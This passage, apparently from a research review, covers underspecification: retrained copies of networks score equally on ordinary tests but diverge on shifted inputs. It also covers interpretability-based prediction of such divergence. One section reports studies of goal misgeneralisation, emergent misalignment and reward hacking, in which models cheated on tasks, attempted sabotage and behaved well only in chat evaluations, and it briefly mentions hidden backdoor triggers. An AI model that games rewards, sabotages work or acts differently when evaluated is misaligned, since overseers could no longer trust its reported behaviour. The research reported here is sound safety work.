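Shortcuts that raise the ordinary test score need a different remedy from shortcuts that don't. Removing the first kind lowers that score, as it did when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layers of their bird and hair-colour networks, but removing the second kind doesn't have to.

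Underspecification also occurs in models with only two adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people at first grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well, but the first predicts that 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 5 per cent. If a program fits the model by gradient descent, its starting guess for D determines which forecast it makes.

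### Fifty copies of an image network

For their main experiment on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs. The BiT copies shared that earlier training and differed only in their fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular task.

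The stress tests were ImageNet-C, which contains artificially damaged versions of the ordinary test photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. The four kinds of damage are at their strongest setting.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
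| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread on pixelated images is about twenty times the spread on ordinary ones. Sampling error can't explain this, since independent errors on 50,000 photographs would give a standard deviation below 0.2 points.

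BiT was more accurate than ResNet on every test, but its accuracy did not always vary less between copies. The spread was two-thirds smaller than ResNet's on pixelated images and more than twice as large on images with altered contrast. Part of that increase may come from a floor effect, because the ResNet copies classified so few of the altered-contrast images correctly that their accuracy had little room to vary.

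Ordinary accuracy poorly predicted which copies would do best on stress tests. For every kind of damage that D'Amour and colleagues examined, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation between ordinary and stress-test accuracy contained zero. On ObjectNet, the correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.47. For BiT it was 0.47, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.71, so ordinary accuracy had some predictive value there.

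Two ResNet copies also gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary test photographs and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet ones. For BiT, the figures were 6 and 25 per cent.

### Medical networks

The same method gave mixed results on networks intended for clinics. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more among the copies on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Sampling error would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from that camera. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared stated confidence with how often the diagnosis was right. This relationship was nearly the same in both copies for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed between them for the new one.

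The evidence from a network that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Ten copies seemed to vary more on some skin types than on the whole test, but the p-values for the four skin types were 0.54, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.03. Miller and colleagues point out that these were uncorrected for multiple comparisons. A simple correction multiplies the smallest p-value by four, which gives 0.12.

Another set of networks predicted kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. D'Amour and colleagues altered the test records by shifting the time of day and removing blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The 15 networks had scored almost equally on the original records, but they did worse and differed more on the altered ones. The changes reversed many decisions in two networks that differed only in their random seed, but the reversals were mostly for different patients or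 at different times in each network. A version trained without any information about the time did equally well on the original records, so relying on the time of day had not improved test scores.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained model, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier varied.

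Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the ordinary test. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a stress test made of sentence pairs that models get wrong if they rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Accuracy on pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

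This difference could hardly have shown up in the ordinary test scores. If one in a thousand of the test's 9,815 pairs had a swapped subject and object, there would be about ten such pairs, and the best and worst copies would differ by less than 0.07 percentage points overall.

All 100 copies shared some weaknesses. Their accuracy on pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers" ranged from 0 to 4 per cent. Five of the six broad categories in HANS gave fairly consistent results across copies, and most of the variation was in the sixth. A developer who tried several seeds could find a copy that handled swapped subjects better, but would need different data or a different model to fix the passive sentences.

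The good and bad copies also seem to be distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the copies by whether the weights of one could be moved to those of another without a large rise in the loss. This gave essentially the same two groups as sorting the copies by their results on this part of HANS.

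D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. They pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the stress-test results. Ordinary accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with HANS accuracy, but about 0.4 with accuracy on two tests with spelling mistakes. Results on different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a copy that passes one may still fail another.

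The seed also affected how far the models relied on stereotypes. In a sentence-similarity task, D'Amour and colleagues had each model score how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. They then correlated each model's gender associations with the proportion of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across copies and was only weakly related to their accuracy on the task.

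### Seeds in large language models

Pretraining a frontier language model fifty times would be too expensive, and nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The closest experiment is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal and colleagues, 2025), which covers fifty pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes. The largest model had 410 million weights, a tiny fraction of the size of current frontier models. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, but a few runs were outliers.

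In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from many random seeds on artificial tasks and tested them on longer sequences than they had seen in training. The networks tended to fall into two clusters, those that coped with the longer sequences and those that didn't, and averaging the results can hide this split. Making the network larger changed the proportion in each cluster, so a capability could seem to appear suddenly when a researcher trained only one network of each size.

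Many recent reports of "seed variance" in language models describe the randomness in how a trained model chooses words, not differences between training runs. Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that this randomness alone can move scores on short mathematics tests by several percentage points. Averaging over more answers reduces that variation but doesn't show how a model from another training run would behave.

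### Why the correlations across models still hold

Miller and colleagues discuss the experiments of D'Amour and colleagues and find "no clear contradiction" with the straight lines that relate accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data across thousands of models. The models on those lines differ in accuracy by tens of percentage points, while copies of one network differ by tenths of a point, and a trend across a wide range may predict little within a narrow one. Age, for example, predicts height well among children between 5 and 15, but hardly at all among children born in the same month.

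If the line has a slope of about 1, a lead of 0.1 points on the ordinary test predicts a lead of about 0.1 points on the new one. That lead is practically useless for choosing between copies if chance differences between them have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, as they did on pixelated images, but a lead of 20 points would still be informative.

Small differences in ordinary test scores between copies of the same network are mostly luck. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and split the test set into two halves. The quarter of the copies that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. Scores on the whole test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, while independent errors on each image would have produced 0.145. The difference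 in variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for real differences in the failure rate.

Jordan then applied the same correction to 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet trained on ImageNet. After correction, the standard deviation in accuracy between copies was 0.034 points on the ordinary distribution, 0.071 on the rebuilt test set of Recht and colleagues, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. The ordinary score therefore accurately summarised how every copy would do on new inputs from the same distribution, but was less accurate for shifted inputs.

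This also makes the near-zero correlations less surprising. If the 50 ResNet-50 copies had the same real spread as Jordan's networks, only about a tenth of the variance in their ordinary test scores would be real (0.034² / 0.11²). Even if the real part predicted the stress-test scores perfectly, the measured correlation would be about 0.3, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 50 copies. The large spread on the stress tests is therefore better evidence of underspecification than the lack of correlation.

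Jordan does not know why the spread grows under a shift, but a formula shows what has to happen. Write e(x) for a copy's error on input x, either 0 or 1, and R for its failure rate. Over repeated training runs,

Var(R) = average of Cov(e(x), e(x′))

where x and x′ are two inputs drawn independently from the distribution. Copies have different failure rates only if an error on one input tends to go with errors on others. On ordinary photographs this hardly happens, so each copy's good and bad luck cancels out. On the sentences with swapped subjects, a single habit affects nearly every item, so a copy tends to get many right or many wrong together.

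Averaging over ten runs still left a wide spread on the cancer images from a new hospital, so the seed does not explain every departure from the line. Miller and colleagues found that training on heavily altered versions of the images reduced this spread but did not eliminate it.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The same ambiguity can affect a whole series of actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts in an environment, and training makes it more likely to take actions that lead to reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the coin game, and the agents learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, since both rules earned the same reward in training.

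When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, so they had kept their skills. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but it pursues a different outcome from the intended one. "Goal" here means the outcome the agent reliably brings about, whether or not the network stores a goal.

In another of their games, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Keys were scarcer than chests in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for.

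Changing the seed might not reveal this kind of ambiguity. If training consistently favours moving right, every copy will move right, just as Shah and colleagues' networks all used the digits and ignored the vehicles. D'Amour and colleagues likewise say their method underestimates the problem, because seeds are only one of many arbitrary choices in training.

### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

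Fine-tuning a language model on one task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as recommending violence or saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

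The same insecure code produced no comparable effect when the requests said it was for a class on computer security, so the code alone did not cause the change. One plausible explanation is that the original examples fit both a narrow rule about code and a broader pattern of harming the user, and that fine-tuning strengthened both.

Later researchers reproduced the effect but found very different rates. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) used harmful advice on subjects such as medicine instead of code. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) returned to insecure code and tested nine open models. The rate rose from 0.07 per cent before fine-tuning to only 0.68 per cent after it. The effect therefore seems to be real, but its size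 depends heavily on the model and the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, so the effect may also be easy to reverse.

None of these models had a clean record on general questions. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe a closer case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments, where it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in chat-like evaluations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks, so a developer who relied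 on the chat results would have missed the problem.

Developers can also deliberately train a model to behave differently when it meets a rare cue that ordinary tests do not contain.

### Possibility and frequency

One objection is that many of these experiments were built to be ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in the same place on every training level, and MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the information about cheating. McCoy and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Weber and colleagues, in which 50 copies of a network all scored above 99 per cent on an ordinary test but ranged from nearly 0 to over 90 per cent on another. Their records were as close to clean as any in this literature, but the copies had learned an artificial symbol-replacement task, and their training data left out certain types of example.

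The objection is weaker for the BERT and retina experiments, because BERT was fine-tuned on ordinary sentences that nobody had selected to make the rule ambiguous, and the retina network used real clinical photographs. Ambiguity can therefore arise without anyone designing it. Even an artificial pair of copies with equal records and different behaviour is enough to refute the claim that such a record determines behaviour on other inputs.

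The number of errors a copy makes in use depends on how often it receives the inputs it gets wrong. A copy that gets every swapped sentence wrong will make few errors in a service where such sentences make up one request in 100,000, but many in one that summarises who did what to whom in witness statements. Stress tests don't measure how common such inputs are, because their designers choose inputs on which they expect models to fail. The results of Betley and colleagues also depended on the choice of questions. The rate of misaligned answers was about 6 per cent, rather than 20, on a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance.

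## Looking inside trained networks to predict behaviour on new inputs

The differences between retrained copies of a network are already in their weights before anyone runs a stress test, so in principle a researcher could find them by examining the networks. Interpretability researchers try to do this by recording the activity inside a network, or changing part of it and watching the output, to work out which features and circuits produce the answers.

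Most of this work explains behaviour already observed. Fewer experiments have used it to predict what a network will do with new kinds of input.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A language model that solves arithmetic problems correctly might have learned a general method, such as subtracting column by column, or it might have memorised the answers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models and found something in between. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, the most important components accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. For each arithmetical operation, about 200 neurons (single units) in each later layer, or 1.5 per cent of that layer's neurons, were enough.

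Nikankin and colleagues used a program to sort the important neurons, and it matched 91 per cent of them to at least one simple rule. One neuron became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of just one of the two numbers in the problem. No single rule identifies the right answer, but many rules each raise its score a little. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less.

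The difference between these rules and a real algorithm is smaller than it sounds. If one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, a second favours answers ending in 8 and a third favours answers below 160, together they single out the correct answer, 158. Enough such rules could solve every subtraction below 1,000 as reliably as the column method, though they would not work on longer numbers. The researchers also defined the types of rule themselves, and their models read a number such as 226 as one symbol, which hides its digits. They accept that models reading single digits might work differently.

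Knowing the rules barely helped to identify the sums the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones to see whether the model fails when too few rules apply. On average, more rules applied to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right. The rules' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower in the sums it got wrong.

### Orbits without gravity

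Johannes Kepler could use the shape of a planet's orbit to predict where the planet would be. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also gives the force on the planet, and it applies to much more than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions.

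They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on r.

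Vafa and colleagues call their general method an inductive bias probe. It examines what a network learns from a small amount of new data instead of reading its internal activity. The simplest version involves a counter that moves along a row of five squares. The network reads sequences of moves, each of them left, right or stay. From the first square, "right, left, right" and "stay, stay, right" both lead to the second, so a network that keeps track of the position should treat them alike. The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on a few labelled sequences, and see how it labels others. They repeat this with many random labellings. Write φ(x) for the square where sequence x ends and m(x) for the label that the fine-tuned network gives it. The probe measures two probabilities, in which the bar means "given that":

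R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Both R and D are needed, because a network that gives every sequence the same label has a perfect R but a D of zero. A transformer scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal.

The results for the board game Othello suggest that the networks had instead learned which moves were legal. After fine-tuning to reconstruct the board, a network often got pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Its original training had rewarded it only for predicting moves, and different boards can allow the same moves.

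*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes a similar gap in a network trained on random routes through a city. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow the same continuations. The network scored 100 per cent on one measure of this when the measure covered only the next turn, but 50 per cent when it covered longer continuations.

Networks may still be able to learn a coherent model. In the same paper, a network trained on artificial Othello games kept playing almost perfectly after the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, while a network trained on championship games failed at once. Artificial games probably include a wider range of positions, so the training data may matter more than the type of network.

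The orbit experiment may also be flawed, because the positions may contain too little information to work out the force, even for someone who knows Newton's law. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The comparison model that did recover the law received the masses directly. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, describes the reason for the failure as unclear. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation from orbits.

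The probe has some predictive value. Networks that scored better on it also did better after fine-tuning on other tasks that depend on the Othello board, such as predicting which colour has more pieces. However, these were new tasks, not new inputs to the original task.

### Equal outputs and different organisation

A billing program might store the tax rate once or repeat it in twenty places. Both versions print the same bills, but when the rate changes, someone has to edit twenty lines in the second version and may miss one. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce networks like the second version. Under its "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, the information behind a single regularity ends up in separate, redundant pieces (fractured), and behaviours that should be independent affect one another (entangled).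 According to *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), such faults are largely invisible on ordinary data.

The hypothesis matters most for networks that somebody will retrain or edit. If two networks give the same output for every possible input, they can behave differently only after such a change, even if one is fractured inside. If their outputs match only on the tested inputs, the fractured network may also do worse on other inputs, but that claim needs separate evidence.

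### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested whether a trained network's behaviour on new inputs can be predicted by inspecting it. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 round brackets, on training data that two rules fit equally well. Let o(j) be the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols of a string, c(j) the number of closing brackets among them, and n the string's length.

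Counting rule: o(n) = c(n)

Nesting rule: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The rules disagree on the string `())(`. It has two brackets of each kind, so the counting rule accepts it, but the nesting rule rejects it because its first three symbols are one opening bracket and two closing ones, which makes o(3) less than c(3).

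Li and colleagues trained 270 networks, 15 for each combination of depth (one, two or three layers), attention heads per layer (two or four) and weight decay (three levels). All of them reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on held-out strings of the kind used in training. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings, such as `)(`, that the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them.

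Only 53 per cent of the networks followed one of the two rules on at least 80 per cent of the unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues therefore overstate how cleanly the networks divide when they describe rule-following as categorical, meaning that each network follows one rule or the other.

### Reading the rule from attention

An attention head gives each earlier symbol in the input a weight, and combines information from the symbols in proportion to these weights. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of each string, where the network classifies the string. In some heads, the weights separated the positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, such as the third in `())(`, from all the others. Familiar strings that break both rules can also contain such positions, so they could find these heads without using any string on which the rules differ. They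 called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both.

One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads, and none of them learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the networks that did so, 68 per cent had a hierarchical head.

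Some of this success is possible without inspecting the networks, because the number of layers and the weight decay are already good predictors of which rule a network will follow. To find out how much the heads add to these predictors, Li and colleagues made predictions for networks they had left out of the analysis. The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing would score 0.5.

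| Basis of the prediction | Left-out networks chosen at random | Left-out networks with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has already tested many networks with the same settings would predict a new network's behaviour better from those results than by inspecting the network. Inspection helps when nobody has tested the settings before. However, the researchers knew which two rules they had to tell apart, and the developer of a larger model rarely knows which rules to look for.

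The method also worked on English, though less well. Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turn statements into questions. In the training sentences, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. But for "The newt that doesn't sing does dance", moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does the newt that doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't the newt that sing does dance?"

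Fifty-nine of these networks had a head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of these 59, 76 per cent mostly followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences, and they made up 85 per cent of all the networks that did, so about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule. Predicting that every network would follow it would be right for about 67 per cent of them, and predicting it only for networks with such a head would be right for about 72 per cent. The gain is small, but the training settings can't explain it, because the networks differed in little except their random seeds.

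### Removing the predictive heads

Li and colleagues tested whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule. They gave every earlier symbol equal weight in all heads, which erases the attention patterns. Some networks then followed the rule less, as expected if these heads carry it out, but others followed it more.

The difference came from the type of head. Violation-detecting heads always focus on the violations, and networks with these heads got worse without them. Sign-matching heads focus on the violations only if the string's final position is a violation, and otherwise on the other positions. In the unfamiliar strings the two totals are always equal at the end, so the final position is never a violation and sign-matching heads focus on the positions that obey the rule. Networks with sign-matching heads improved when the researchers erased the patterns.

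The presence of a head can therefore predict that a network follows the nesting rule even though the head itself works against the rule. A sign-matching head can work only if the network represents where the violations are, which may be why such heads appear in networks that follow the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are either by-products of learning the rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

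The surprising result depends on classifying the heads by their attention on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by familiar strings alone, removing either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. In the English networks, removing the predictive heads changed the results by less than a percentage point.

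Removal lowered accuracy on familiar bracket strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but changed many networks' behaviour on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but are unreliable on others. Interpretability researchers often judge whether a component matters by removing it and running the network on familiar inputs. Even if nothing changes, the component may still matter for other kinds of input.

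### A rule that never shows on familiar data

On the unfamiliar strings, eighteen of the bracket networks followed a third rule, accepting only strings that began with an opening bracket. This rule would be right only about 75 per cent of the time on familiar strings, because it accepts all the good strings but also half of the bad ones. These networks were right at least 99 per cent of the time on familiar strings, so they must have used another method there.

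All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60 per cent of the networks trained that way. Many of the one-layer networks that ended with the counting rule also seemed to go through a first-symbol phase earlier in training. Li and colleagues think the 18 networks' rule is left over from that phase. In their explanation, later training suppressed the rule on familiar strings, where it caused errors, but not on strings that never appeared in training. They think weight decay would have removed the leftover circuit.

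Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers and the nesting rule more common in networks with two. A preference for simple rules can explain this only if the measure of simplicity depends on the number of layers.

### Predicting errors one at a time

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had answered a particular question correctly. The best predictions came from examining the parts of the model that cause its answers. One of the five tasks was to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. To do this reliably, a model has to compare the price with the limits and combine the results.

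The researchers first found where the model stores such an intermediate result by copying parts of its activity from one question to another until they found a part that changed the answer in the way the logic of the task requires. They then copied the stored result from a new question into the processing of several questions that the model was known to answer correctly. If those answers changed as they should, the model had probably computed the intermediate result properly, and the researchers predicted that its answer to the new question was right.

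They then changed details that should make no difference, such as the currency, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy. With an unfamiliar currency, their method had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. It was the best method for eight of ten such changes. It did not beat confidence on ordinary questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, probably because questions about law and algebra have little in common beyond their format. Confidence also did better on an instruction-following task with longer prompts (0.93 versus 0.86).

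This is consistent with the bracket experiment, because the two involve different kinds of prediction. Huang and colleagues classify the answers of a single model, and must run it on each new question before making a prediction. Their method could give warnings while the model is in use, but it would not tell a developer beforehand how often to expect them. Li and colleagues classify networks, and predict how each will behave on strings it has not yet processed. For that purpose they can use any feature that reliably predicts the behaviour, whether or not it helps to cause it.

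### An illusion for a language model

Knowing a network's mechanism can also suggest where to look for failures. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a text whose lines have a fixed width, it can break each line in the right place, although it receives the text as a list of numbered fragments that don't show how long a line is. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Some attention heads add up the lengths of the fragments since the last line break. Others compare this count with the width of earlier lines, and the model then compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. If a line has room for 50 characters and already contains 42, "aluminum" and the space before it will not fit, so the model starts a new line. When the researchers replaced the count inside the model with a different one, the line breaks changed to match.

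The researchers then looked for text that would disrupt the count. They ran the counting heads on many other kinds of document and found that heads which normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to the symbols @@ instead. Programmers' records of changes to a file use @@ as a marker, and it can make sense to start counting from there. When the researchers inserted @@ into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

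Most of the 180 pairs of characters tested had only a moderate effect, and the line break usually remained the model's top prediction. The few pairs that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from computer code, and pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

An ordinary test on prose would probably have missed this failure. Gurnee and colleagues used the mechanism to decide which heads to watch, then found the clue by watching those heads on unfamiliar text, so they did not deduce the failure from the mechanism alone.

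### Features that do not carry over

Tracing a whole mechanism takes a great deal of work, so researchers also use automatic methods to list a model's features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the internal activity of the first. It approximates each record of activity x as a sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)wᵢ

where wᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and the total activity of the features. As a result, only a few features are active at once, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Researchers can also steer the model by turning a feature's activity up or down.

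In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then in commercial use, with sets of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. Others responded to insecure code or to deception, and changing their activity changed the model's output to match. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest set were never active in a sample of ten million text fragments. Templeton and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features reflect the model's actual computation.

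The interpretation of a feature has the same weakness as a clean evaluation record, because it rests on the inputs someone has examined. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training texts mention no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that responds to the male doctors might represent doctors or men, and there is no way to tell which from the texts.

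Similar problems occur in practice. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Kissane and others that a feature for refusing requests, taken from chat conversations, did not carry over when the same model received text from the web. They also cite evidence that steering along one direction can work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others. Li and colleagues cite the refusal case and two 2025 papers, one by Kantamneni and others and one by Smith and others at Google DeepMind, as evidence that a feature that controls behaviour on one distribution may not control it on another. The DeepMind team announced in its paper's title that it was giving a lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so two teams could list different features for the same model.

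Features can still be useful for narrower purposes. Lee and colleagues describe Sieve, a system that strengthened a model's features for regular expressions, the search patterns programmers use, and so improved its results on problems that needed such patterns. This requires the features to work on only one known kind of input, which is much less demanding than predicting behaviour on unknown kinds.

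### Evidence from deployed models

Two of these studies examined the commercial models Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which have since been succeeded by much more capable ones. The studies show that researchers can find meaningful features in a model of that size and trace how it performs one task. Neither was designed to forecast how often the model would fail on a new population of inputs. Li and colleagues forecast the rules of networks with between about 50,000 and 19 million weights. They expect the same analysis to be harder in larger models, where individual heads matter less and nobody has a list of the rules the model might follow.

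A feature alone is also weak evidence of how a model will behave. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the features for deception, since a model can represent lies without telling any. The line-breaking circuit is much better understood, partly because the researchers who found it chose a task that the model performs consistently well. They recommend such tasks because the mechanisms tend to be clearer, but developers most need forecasts for tasks on which a model is less consistent.

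## What happened after deployment

The most direct way to check an evaluation record is to compare it with how the network behaves once people use it. Published comparisons can show that a record failed to predict later behaviour, but they can't show how often records fail, because hospitals and developers have little to write up when new software works as promised or an update causes no complaints. Trials that researchers registered in advance and forecasts that a developer fixed before looking at the outcome are less exposed to this selection bias.

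### Chest X-rays from another hospital

One of the best-known medical examples is a study of networks that no hospital was using. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on stored chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They simulated a move to another hospital by testing each network on X-rays from elsewhere. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it.

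| Training hospitals | New patients, same hospitals | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically clear. The other two involve Indiana, which supplied only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop there.

The network with the best record also had the largest drop. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at the NIH. If an X-ray with pneumonia is paired with one without from the pooled test, the one with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH in nearly three-quarters of cases. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays from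 the two hospitals, partly because technicians place metal tokens in the picture to mark left and right. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the jointly trained network had AUROCs of only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues confirmed the cause by building training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. With a pneumonia prevalence of 5 per cent at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 in Indiana. Because the shortcut raised the pooled score but lowered the Indiana score, a developer who chose the network with the higher pooled score would have picked the worse one for Indiana.

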